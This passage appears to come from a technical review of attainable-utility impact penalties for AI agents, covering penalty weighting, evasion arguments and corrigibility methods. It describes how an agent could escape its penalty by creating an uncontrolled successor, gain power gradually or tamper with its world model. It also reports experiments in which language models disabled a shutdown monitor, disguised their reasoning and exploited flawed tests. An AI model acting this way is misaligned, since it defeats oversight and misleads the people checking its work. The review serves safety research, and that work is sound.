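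At λ = 0.67 the agent earns 0.33 for finishing. At λ = 1.2 it would earn −0.2, and since doing nothing earns 0, it stays outside.

The formula penalizes finishing the task as if the agent had lost all its abilities, because the episode ends there. The agent in the earlier vase example carries on after its task, so it completes the task at any λ up to about 24. The limit also depends on the reward. If the goal were worth 10, the agent would enter it at any λ below 10.

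The same arithmetic probably explains why the model-free agent in the off-switch gridworld left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those weights the agent gains nothing by reaching the goal, so it has no reason to stay on, even if the penalty is no better at protecting the switch than it was at lower weights.

The lower end of the useful range depends on how much damage the penalty detects. Suppose that the safe route round a crate takes two steps longer than wedging it in a corner, and that wedging it removes a tenth of the agent's attainable utility. With γ at 0.996, two steps of delay cost the agent about 0.8% of the 1 − λ it earns for finishing. Ignoring the small penalties for ordinary movement, it takes the safe route if

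0.1λ > 0.008 · (1 − λ),

which is when λ is above about 0.07. The designer can then choose almost anything between 0.07 and 1. If wedging the crate removed only a thousandth of the agent's attainable utility, λ would have to be between 0.89 and 1.

### Starting high and working down

Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job. An agent that is too cautious wastes time but breaks nothing, so starting high seems safer than starting low.

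Lindner and colleagues object that a step down may take the agent straight from inaction to harm. Suppose again that an agent can earn 1 by smashing through a vase or 0.95 by walking round it, but that the scaled penalties are now 0.60 and 0.56. The designer starts at λ = 8 and halves it after each trial:

| λ | AUP reward for smashing | AUP reward for walking round | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
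| 8 | −3.80 | −3.53 | Nothing |
| 4 | −1.40 | −1.29 | Nothing |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.17 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | Smashes the vase |

The agent would have walked round the vase at any λ between 1.25 and about 1.70, but the designer never tried a value in that range. Halving λ at each step can miss any range whose top is less than twice its bottom. Smaller steps would have found this one, but the designer can't know beforehand how small the steps must be. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that the useful range might be very small and hard to find safely.

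Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice when λ has become too low. The designer can see that the agent has started to do its job, but some of the agent's effects may take years to appear, and the agent may foresee them when the designer does not. The search then ends at the first λ that looks successful. The search is also risky outside a simulator, because one trial below the safe range may do the damage the penalty was supposed to prevent.

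Sometimes there is no useful range to find. The agent walks round the vase only if that beats both smashing it and doing nothing:

(reward for smashing − reward for walking) / (penalty for smashing − penalty for walking) < λ < reward for walking / penalty for walking

Some λ satisfies both conditions only if walking earns more reward per unit of penalty than smashing does. In the original example, walking earns 0.95/0.04, or about 24, and smashing earns 1/0.30, or about 3.3. In the chaotic version, where the penalty is 0.58 for walking and 0.60 for smashing, walking earns 1.64 and smashing earns 1.67, so no λ works. The chemical plant described by Lindner and colleagues has the same problem, because its poisonous reaction yields more product per kilogram of waste than the harmless one.

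### The price of a constraint

A designer may find it easier to state a limit than a weight, for example that no action may remove more than 10% of the agent's attainable utility. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight that makes an agent respect such a limit. In the original vase example, the 10% limit rules out smashing the vase but allows the agent to walk round it. Any λ between 0.19 and 24 also leads the agent to walk round the vase.

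Limiting the penalty doesn't always have the same effect as weighting it by λ. In the chaotic version, a limit of 59% would make the agent walk round the vase, but no value of λ does. This works only if the limit applies to each action rather than to the average over many occasions. If the average penalty may be 0.58, the agent does best by smashing the vase about 97% of the time and otherwise doing nothing, which earns 0.967 on average, compared with 0.95 for walking round it.

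A designer can also limit how much task performance the agent gives up. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method of this kind by Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which the task comes first and the agent reduces side effects within an allowed loss of performance, called slack. The two versions of the vase example show how the rules differ:

| Rule | Penalties of 0.30 and 0.04 | Penalties of 0.60 and 0.58 |
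|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with λ = 0.67 | Walks round | Smashes |
| No action with a penalty above 0.10 | Walks round | Does nothing |
| Lowest penalty among plans that earn at least 90% of the best reward | Walks round | Walks round |
| Lowest penalty first, then highest reward | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Slack gives the right answer in both columns, but an agent that follows this rule never refuses a task. If every way of doing the task destroyed the vase, the agent would destroy the vase. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order by putting a constraint on harm to people first. The agent pursues its own objective only among the actions that satisfy that constraint.

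### Punishing the worst-served objective

All these rules combine the auxiliary objectives as AUP does, by adding up the changes. A loss of 6 on one objective therefore counts the same as a loss of 1 on each of six. A designer who thinks the concentrated loss is worse could square each loss before adding, which gives 36 in the first case and 6 in the second. Squaring would help in the locked storeroom only if one of the auxiliary objectives depended on the staff reaching their medicine.

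Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested several combinations that give extra weight to whatever the agent is doing worst at. The best of them transforms each objective's score x before adding:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

The function is concave, so each further gain counts for less and each further loss counts for more. Suppose one plan scores 10 on the task and −3 on safety, while another scores 6 and −1. A plain sum favors the first plan by 7 to 5. After the transformation, the first plan is worth 2.4 − 19.1 = −16.7 and the second is worth 1.95 − 1.72 = 0.23, so the agent chooses the second.

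Smith and colleagues compared this function with an existing threshold method, which first secures a set level of safety and then maximizes the task reward. Their four gridworlds included one where the agent may drop and break the bottles it carries, and one where it can push a box irretrievably into a corner. In each, the designer had written an explicit penalty for the side effect. Every method eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the researchers scored the agents while they were still learning. They also multiplied the task reward or the side-effect penalty by factors from 0.01 to 100, to see how much the choice of units mattered. Higher scores are better:

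| Change of units | Bottles, concave function | Bottles, threshold | Box, concave function | Box, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.57 | 2.55 | 11.06 | 10.91 |
| Task reward × 100 | 5.38 | 2.04 | 10.86 | 9.90 |
| Side-effect penalty × 100 | −4.33 | −0.21 | 2.97 | 10.67 |
| Side-effect penalty × 0.1 | 6.86 | 0.52 | −14.36 | −15.24 |

Both methods worked well even when the task reward was a hundred times too large, which would overwhelm an ordinary weighted sum. The concave function still works because its logarithm flattens large gains. But both methods still need a penalty of the right size. When the penalty was a tenth of its proper size, every method the researchers tried did badly in the world with the box.

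These experiments had only two objectives, whereas AUP may use 30. Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with many objectives may become paralyzed if it always judges an action by its worst effect, because almost any action harms at least one objective. If an action has an independent 50% chance of harming each of 30 random objectives, the chance that it harms none is less than one in a billion. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the concave rule rejects an action that a plain sum would allow and the agent has no other workable plan.

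### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the agent maximizes the first objective, then uses the second only to choose among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. This requires no exchange rate between objectives. The order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) gave learning algorithms for such agents, proved that the algorithms converge to policies with the right priorities, and used them to impose safety constraints.

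Many lexicographic methods add a threshold, so the agent stops trying to improve the first objective once it is good enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, some of which could fail to reach the goal. The difficulty is that the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's value from the values of the states it leads to, does not apply to thresholded methods.

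AUP's penalty needs such a threshold if it is to take priority over the task. The no-op always has a penalty of zero, and nearly every other action changes some attainable utility slightly, so an agent that strictly minimized the penalty before considering its task would hardly ever act.

Nayebi gives an agent five utilities in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. Because the off-switch has its own, higher-ranking utility, the low-impact utility, Nayebi's version of AUP, does not have to protect it alone. In the one-step game Nayebi analyzes first, the agent always waits for a person's approval before acting.

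Nayebi builds this order as a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. If the task utility lies between −B and B, the agent's choice can change it by at most 2B. For low impact to always take priority over the task, its weight times the smallest penalty that matters, c, must be more than 2B times the task's weight. With B at 1, the impact weight must be over 20 times the task weight if c is 0.1, and over 2,000 times if c is 0.001. If penalties could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would be enough. The designer still has to choose weights, but any large enough gap will work.

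Nayebi also proves a limit on how often an agent with slightly wrong utilities will break one of the safety rules over many steps. The theorem assumes that the margin by which each safety utility wins is larger than

2Wγ/(1 − γ),

where W is the sum of all the weights, with the task's multiplied by B. This is a much stronger assumption than it looks. The margin for low impact is always smaller than the impact weight. W is more than four times the impact weight, because three of the other utilities have larger weights. Both can be true only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which requires a discount factor below 1/9. An agent with that discount factor gives a reward two steps away barely 1% of its value, while the AUP gridworlds used a discount factor of 0.996. Nayebi suggests finding ways to widen the gaps automatically as γ approaches 1, but larger weights also increase W, so the limit of 1/9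 would remain. The paper has no experiments with such an agent.

### Adjusting λ after each outcome

Overman and Bayati do not try to find the right λ in advance. Their method starts with a guess and corrects it while the agent is working. In each round, the agent proposes several actions, rates how useful each would be, and takes the one with the highest value of

usefulness − λ · penalty.

The penalty is again the total difference between the auxiliary evaluators' scores for the action and for the cautious alternative. Someone then observes how much harm the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method updates the weight:

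New λ = old λ + η · (harm − target)

The target is the average harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With a target of 5% and η at 0.1, a fully harmful outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless outcomes to offset the increase from one harmful outcome, so λ is steady only when one outcome in 20 is harmful.

The bound on average harm follows from adding up these updates. After n rounds,

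average harm = target + (final λ − starting λ)/(ηn).

So average harm can stay well above the target only if λ keeps rising, and λ can't rise for long. At some level, which Overman and Bayati call the safe λ, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the agent always takes the cautious alternative. The harm is then zero and λ falls. A single update can carry λ past the safe level by η at most, which gives

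average harm ≤ target + [(safe λ − starting λ)/η + 1]/n.

Suppose the target is 5%, the safe λ is 1, the starting λ is 0, η is 0.1, and the agent acts for 100 rounds. The bound is 0.05 + (10 + 1)/100, or 16%. After 1,000 rounds it is about 6%. The actual rate of harm can come close to the 100-round bound. If the agent prefers a harmful action whenever λ is below 1, it does harm in each of the first 11 rounds and in 15 of the first 100. Starting with a high λ works well here because λ comes down by itself. With a starting λ of 1, the bound for 100 rounds is 6%.

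The proof holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It does need a harmless cautious alternative and a penalty above zero for every other action, because no λ could stop a harmful action that the evaluators scored exactly like the cautious one. Reports of harm can be late or slightly wrong, but this weakens the bound. If they arrive up to 20 rounds late, the bound in the example rises from 16% to 36%. Random errors mostly cancel over time, but if observers consistently miss half of the harm, the true long-run average can be twice the target.

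Poor evaluators make the method slow. The safe λ is at most B/κ, where B is the most usefulness any action can add over the cautious alternative and κ is the smallest penalty any harmful action receives. If B is 1 and κ is 0.01, this limit is 100. If λ starts at zero and η is 0.1, the agent would then need about 100,000 rounds to bring the bound within one percentage point of the target.

The guarantee comes from the feedback and the harmless fallback. The proof would hold even if the evaluators' scores had nothing to do with harm, as long as they differed between actions. The agent would then meet the target by giving up useful and harmful actions more or less indiscriminately. Better evaluators let the agent do more useful work while still meeting the target. λ also rises only after harm has happened, which is too late for the irreversible damage that AUP was meant to prevent.

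### Five evaluators and a text game

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of choose-your-own-adventure games in which many choices that advance the player are unethical. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as evaluators. Each evaluator rated the available choices on one ethical criterion: harm, honesty, respect for other people's autonomy, fairness, or loyalty. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the ethical violations in each choice, and the choice with the fewest served as the cautious alternative. The researchers counted only violations beyond that minimum, so unavoidable violations did not count against the agent.

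The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games:

| Agent | First game, violations | First game, reward | Second game, violations | Second game, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the cautious alternative | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

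In the first game, a 10% target halved the violation rate and reduced the reward by about 9%, a drop smaller than the typical variation between runs. In the second game, the same target reduced the reward by almost a quarter. With a 5% target, the violation rate was slightly above 5% in both games, which the bound allows for short runs. The method also kept harm close to its targets in an experiment with a coding agent.

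The researchers told the evaluators what kinds of harm to look for, so the experiment does not test random objectives. It shows that a group of weaker models can restrain a stronger one if they know what to watch for.

The games also don't show whether the evaluators were needed. Before the agent acted, a model had already counted the violations for every choice, because the method needed those counts to find the cautious alternative. An agent with strict priorities could have used the counts directly, by taking the most useful choice among those with the fewest violations. It would have had no counted violations and would probably have earned more than the cautious agent, which picked at random when choices tied. Overman and Bayati do not report this comparison.

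Their comparison with a fixed λ is closer to the original AUP. In a gridworld of 120 squares, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on wildlife, which is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The eight auxiliary objectives are Q-values, one for avoiding harm to each species, so they are not random either. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent did harm on 22.5% of its steps and earned a reward of 62. With an adjustable λ and a target of 22.5%, it did harm on 22.9% of its steps and earned 70.

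Most of the benefit came from being cautious at the right time. In sample runs of 70 steps, the adjustable agent did less harm than the fixed one in summer, 61 against 88. In winter it did more, 55 against 19, but it visited 36 squares instead of 19. Across both runs it did slightly more harm in total. The researchers designed this world so that no single λ would suit both seasons, and the result is therefore weak evidence of how much adjustment would help in a steadier world.

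### Other tests with language-model agents

Several recent experiments address the same problem in language-model agents, but with objectives that someone specified. For example, Ellis and colleagues trained coding assistants with a reward based on a rough measure of the programmer's influence, which led the assistants to leave decisions to the programmer.

*RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents with a reward for the result and a separate penalty for breaking stated rules, such as reading a record before changing it, or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on results learned to do the work but broke the rules, while agents trained with the penalty did the work and broke almost none. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, but the small model tested rarely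 completed a task with or without it, so the result doesn't show that the agent stayed useful. The approach works for rules that a designer can write down and a program can check, whereas AUP was meant for side effects that nobody had thought to write a rule about.

Those side effects are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent did something the user had not authorized, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. The rate of unauthorized actions differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of their tasks, so an agent's success rate is a poor guide to how much damage it does.

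As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of AUP with random objectives on a language-model agent. These office tasks would be a demanding test, because deleting the wrong support ticket changes what the agent can do by about as much as deleting the right one. The penalty would barely distinguish the two, and a higher λ would make the agent less likely to delete either.

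## Whether the penalty still binds a highly capable agent

The AUP agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife could push crates and create or destroy cells, but they could not build another machine, persuade anyone to help them, or revise their own description of the world. A change in the agent's own abilities is a reasonable guide to an action's effects when the agent can only affect the world directly. A highly capable agent would have other ways to affect it, such as through machines it builds or people it persuades.

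### Penalties that refer to the agent

Naiff and Goel call an impact measure indexical if it depends on what the agent itself could attain. AUP and relative reachability are indexical. If an auxiliary objective counts painted widgets, AUP measures how many the robot itself could paint. A non-indexical penalty would count the widgets that actually get painted, whoever paints them.

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong objected that a limit on an agent's own gains need not limit what the agent brings about. The argument has four premises:

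1. The penalty depends only on what this agent could attain, including anything it could get done by giving orders.
2. A separate system that does not take the agent's orders could serve the agent's primary goal in ways the agent could not.
3. The agent can create such a system without much change in its own attainable utilities.
4. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has a penalty of zero whenever it does nothing, whatever the separate system is doing.

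The agent can therefore cause very large effects at a very small penalty. Premises 1 and 4 come straight from the formula and premise 2 is hard to deny, so the dispute is about premise 3.

This evasion works only if the agent cannot control the new system. If it could, AUP would count everything the system could do on command towards the agent's own attainable utility and penalize the gain. An agent that evades the penalty this way therefore cannot call the system back.

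An agent can't evade a rule against losing abilities in the same way. If the new system gets in the agent's way, the agent's abilities fall and the penalty applies. If they don't fall, the agent has done what the rule requires. Naiff and Goel therefore conclude that the objection does not directly break relative reachability, which penalizes only losses. The objection is a bigger problem for AUP, because the penalty on gains, which an agent might evade, is the part meant to make it accept shutdown.

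AUP might penalize the act of creating the system, because building anything takes time and materials, and the agent would have to avoid both gains and losses on every auxiliary objective. Armstrong replied with gridworlds, worked out on paper, in which the measured change stays at zero. Armstrong then argued that a superintelligent agent could usually keep the change at zero too, since nobody has proved it impossible, but conceded that this was the part of the argument most open to criticism. The inference is weak, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible does not show that it is possible. But a designer who relies on the penalty to restrain a superintelligent agent needs a proof of impossibility.

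The obvious fix is to count the abilities of whatever the agent creates. That requires a rule for telling a new agent from a tool or a conveyor belt. A looser rule that counted everyone's abilities would penalize the robot for teaching a worker a new skill. Naiff and Goel also point out that the agent doesn't have to create anything, since it might persuade a person to act for it.

### When almost everything is reversible

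An agent can also gain power while keeping all its old options, and a penalty that counts only losses does not include this gain. The power then reduces the penalty for later damage, because a change the agent can quickly undo has only a limited effect on its attainable utility. Suppose a robot demolishes a warehouse. With γ at 0.996, a robot that needs 1,000 steps to rebuild it could lose up to 245 of a possible 250 in attainable utility, while one that needs ten steps could lose at most 9.8. The people who used the warehouse have lost the same building in both cases, and the second robot's ability to rebuild helps them only if it does so when they ask.

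AUP should at least penalize the robot for becoming that powerful, but the scale term counteracts this. In the original vase example, smashing the vase changed attainable utilities by 6 out of a total of 20, a scaled penalty of 0.30. For a more powerful agent with a total of 200, the same change would have a scaled penalty of 0.03, so at λ = 0.67 that agent would smash the vase.

Attainable utility also has a maximum, so an agent that can already attain 249 out of 250 can't gain more than 0.4%, however much control it takes. Turner suspected in 2020 that an agent might get from 50% to 90% of the maximum just by being useful and taking basic precautions, while going from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power from people. If so, AUP would measure the more dangerous gain as the smaller one.

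Good planning shrinks the measured gain further. Attainable utility is how well the agent could do by acting optimally, so for a capable planner it already includes power the agent could take but hasn't. Suppose a robot could take control of a factory in 100 steps, and its auxiliary objectives give no reward until then. With γ at 0.996, its attainable utility before the first step is already 67% of what it will be after the takeover. Each step raises it by about 0.4% compared with the no-op, so the scaled penalties for the whole takeover add up to only about 0.4. A robot that hadn't foreseen the takeover would register a far larger change.

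### Small steps

AUP penalizes every step, so an agent can't escape the penalty just by dividing a plan into small parts. It can reduce the penalty, though, because the formula compares each step with the level the agent has just reached. The table adds up the scaled penalties without discounting:

| Change in attainable utility | All at once | 1% at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gain | 9 | 2.3 |
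| Thousandfold gain | 999 | 6.9 |
| Loss of 90% | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The total penalty is larger for gradual losses than for sudden ones, but much smaller for gradual gains than for sudden gains. A fixed limit on each action would be worse than a weighted penalty. Under a 10% limit, an agent could take ten actions that each remove 9% of its remaining attainable utility, which would leave it with 39% of the original amount.

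Nayebi represents the gradual erosion of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1 and rises faster after riskier actions. An agent counts as corrigible only if it never takes an action expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. Nayebi proves that if the agent breaks none of its safety rules, the chance that the meter passes a level x within T rounds is at most e^(−x²/2T). This guarantee is very weak, because for levels close to 1, where people have lost nearly all control, it allows a chance of up to about 61% in a single round and 95% within ten.

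Nayebi's limit on the chance of breaking a rule also loosens quickly, growing by roughly a factor of 1/γ with each round. The theorem requires γ to be below 1/9, so each round multiplies the limit by roughly nine or more. With γ at 0.1, a limit of one in a million for one round becomes about 1% for five rounds and exceeds 100% at seven.

### An agent that measures its own impact

The agent uses its own model of the world to predict what it could attain after an action and after the no-op. Naiff and Goel warn that as this model improves, the agent's idea of impact may drift away from people's. They compare this to a person who loses religious faith and no longer thinks private blasphemy matters. A robot that comes to describe its factory as flows of energy may have nothing in its model that corresponds to an open door.

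The agent also has an incentive to change its model so that its actions appear to have little impact. AI researchers already worry that an agent might tamper with its reward signal. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to tamper with a world model is stronger, because the agent could then also pursue its goals in the real world without being penalized for its impact. In 2023 they found little research on either kind of tampering in connection with low impact.

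Nayebi's version of AUP penalizes changes in what the agent believes, so it can also miss harm that the agent causes by mistake. Suppose that one auxiliary utility is 1 when the off-switch works and 0 when it doesn't, and that the agent cuts a cable without knowing that the switch depends on it. The agent was 99% sure that the switch worked and still is, so the penalty is zero. Nayebi's theorems allow for errors in the learned utilities, but they assume a limit on the largest error in any possible history, which a low average error on test data doesn't guarantee. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action will also tend to pick actions whose penalties its model underestimates.

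### The agent's own goal as the auxiliary objective

Turner's main reply, in 2020, was to replace the random auxiliary objectives with the primary reward itself. An agent usually wants power so that it can pursue its own goal. If AUP measures a different ability, a clever agent may find a plan that greatly increases its power to pursue that goal while leaving the measured ability unchanged. It can't do that if the two are the same. The revised formula is

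Penalty = λ · max(V(after the action) − V(after the no-op), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, ∅))

where V and Q are values for the primary reward, averaged over possible next states. Immediate reward doesn't count, so the robot can make widgets without a penalty but can't freely become better at making them. The denominator is what the agent loses by wasting one step, which stops the penalty from fading as the agent grows more powerful.

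This deals well with the foreseen takeover. If the takeover serves the primary reward, each of the 100 steps now has a penalty of about λ, so the total before discounting is about 100λ, compared with 0.4λ before. But any progress towards any reward has the same penalty, as the widget robot's choice between shoving the painting machine over and walking round it shows:

- Shoving is worth 9 − 1.11λ in total.
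- Walking round is worth 8.1 − λ.

Shoving is better at every λ below 8.1. Above 8.1 both totals are negative and the robot stands still, so no value of λ makes it walk round.

Krakovna made this objection in general terms. She thought that a penalty based on the agent's own reward would directly oppose the task, so the agent would either do nothing or simply maximize its reward. She also argued that such a penalty could not prevent side effects even in principle. If an AI's job were to design viruses in a laboratory, the penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its job, but would not discourage it from letting a virus escape.

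Turner agreed that the formula would do badly in SafeLife, but he had designed it for a different danger. He thought a superintelligent agent would avoid breaking vases while people still had power over it, so the priority was to stop it from taking that power. Krakovna was not convinced that this covers the worst cases, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war could be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world. Her examples are a serious problem for the formula because it ignores every loss.

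The proposal doesn't answer Armstrong's objection either, because it still measures what this particular agent could attain. Armstrong argued that the deeper problem is that an agent can change its attainable utility by restricting its own future actions. Turner basically agreed. The problem had remained after every other fix, which he took as some evidence that it was harder than the others.

Turner described another idea on AXRP, redefining "doing nothing". The agent's default could be to ask engineers to inspect its plan and then wait a month or two. If the engineers would reject the plan and shut the agent down, its attainable utility under the default is low, so carrying out the plan would bring a large penalty. This could catch a harmful plan before it starts, even one made of many small steps. It depends on the agent correctly predicting the engineers' reaction and honestly describing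 the plan to them.

Turner's confidence in these penalties was limited from the start and later fell. In 2020 Turner gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal was better than penalizing gains in its ability to achieve other goals, but only a 25% chance that any simple formula could prevent catastrophe. By the 2021 interview, Turner was leaning towards the view that there is no clean way to stop an agent from taking power within the framework of utility maximization. Turner acknowledges in the dissertation that it offers no reliable way to stop agents from seeking power.

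Some of Turner's doubts would remain even if the penalty formula were perfect. If a penalty has a setting for how much impact an AI may have, Turner expects competing firms to keep raising it. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* adds that people have an incentive to cut corners on any safety measure that takes extra computing or training time. Training may also fail to produce an agent that pursues the reward it was trained on. AUP does not address this problem, which Turner considered more pressing.

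### Penalizing changes in the world

The penalty that Armstrong and Levinstein based on billions of measured quantities is not indexical. Naiff and Goel write it as a list of features, each assigning a number to the state of the world. They measure impact by the largest expected difference between the actual features and those of the baseline world. If one feature is the number of working painting machines, the penalty is the same whether the robot breaks a machine, builds something that breaks it, or persuades a worker to break it.

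But the designer has to supply the list. A penalty on features would protect the medicine in the storeroom if the list included whether staff can open the door. Random auxiliary rewards have some chance of registering a loss that nobody thought of. The feature penalty also applies only to what happens, not to what could happen, so an agent could gain control of every machine in a factory without a penalty if it left the listed features alone. And the agent still uses its own model to predict the features.

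Naiff and Goel suggest learning what counts as impact from human ratings. They expect people to agree more about impact than about what is good, since supporters and opponents of an invasion would both call it a large change. A cautious designer could count an action as impactful if anyone affected by it would call it that. They also suggest training a separate classifier, so that learning about impact doesn't alter the agent's model of the world.

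The evaluators used by Overman and Bayati offer another way to avoid the indexical problem, because they rate proposed actions rather than the agent's abilities. In the coding experiment, the evaluators restrained a stronger model that had deliberately been made adversarial. Such evaluators could rate a plan to create another system poorly, but only if they understood what the plan would do.

### A goal that accepts correction

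Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead changes the agent's goal so that the agent has no reason to resist correction. The agent is first given a way to refuse any update, including shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for each action is then the value that action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, and its discount factor is zero, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

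Suppose an agent's direct route to a target crosses a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour leads past a button that disables such requests. With illustrative values and δ at 0.1, its choices are worth:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Direct route, accepting shutdown | 4 | 8.1 |
| Button first, refusing shutdown | 7 | 7 |
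| Button first, accepting shutdown | 7 | 7.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses shutdown, and if the designer forbids refusal, it presses the button. Under the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformation works for nearly any goal that doesn't place a value on the agent's own goal, and that it doesn't reduce performance before an update arrives. But the agent has no reason to avoid blocking updates if doing so has no downside for it, so the designer has to give interference at least a slight downside.

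Hudson extends the method to systems that the agent creates by adding a penalty, large enough to outweigh any possible gain, for creating any system that would not accept correction. This directly answers Armstrong's concern, but it assumes that the designer already knows which actions create such systems. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests, for now, counting actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction.

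Nayebi instead requires every new agent to inherit the same safety utilities. If someone tampers with those utilities, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a given computer program eventually stops. A procedure that could judge every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. People can still verify particular agents, and Nayebi proves that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, though an agent could misbehave after the last step checked.

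The transformation doesn't make an agent careful. The widget robot still breaks the painting machine, because the shove is worth 9 + δ and walking around is worth only 8.1 + δ. It then accepts a correction that comes too late to prevent the damage.

### What experiments have observed

Researchers have observed some of these failures, but most remain arguments:

| Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Disabling an off-switch or monitor | Observed in gridworlds, including with some AUP variants, and in language models without a penalty |
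| Evading the penalty through a separate system | Examples worked out on paper |
| Gaining power while keeping options | Argument only |
| Misjudging impact because of a poor model | Inaccurate Q-values may explain some of AUP's weaker SafeLife results |
| Tampering with the model to hide impact | Argument only |
| Adding up small steps | Arithmetic only |

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained an AUP agent that escaped its penalty by creating another system. Turner's own-goal formula has had almost no testing. In the Correction gridworld, an agent using it left its off-switch alone whenever λ was above 0.125, compared with a threshold of 1 for the earlier model-free version. However, that world has no vases to break and no way to gain power.

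Hudson's method has more evidence behind it. In a gridworld with one approved and one unapproved source of shutdown requests, the transformed agent usually disabled only the unapproved source. Agents trained in the standard way, agents with an extra reward for updates, and agents with a fixed rule to accept updates almost never did this.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Hudson changed only the instructions:

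| Instructions | Exploited the tests | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with an option to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

With the transformed goal, the models almost stopped resisting shutdown, but they cheated as often as before. Hudson therefore considers methods such as AUP complementary, since an agent that accepts correction can still do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.
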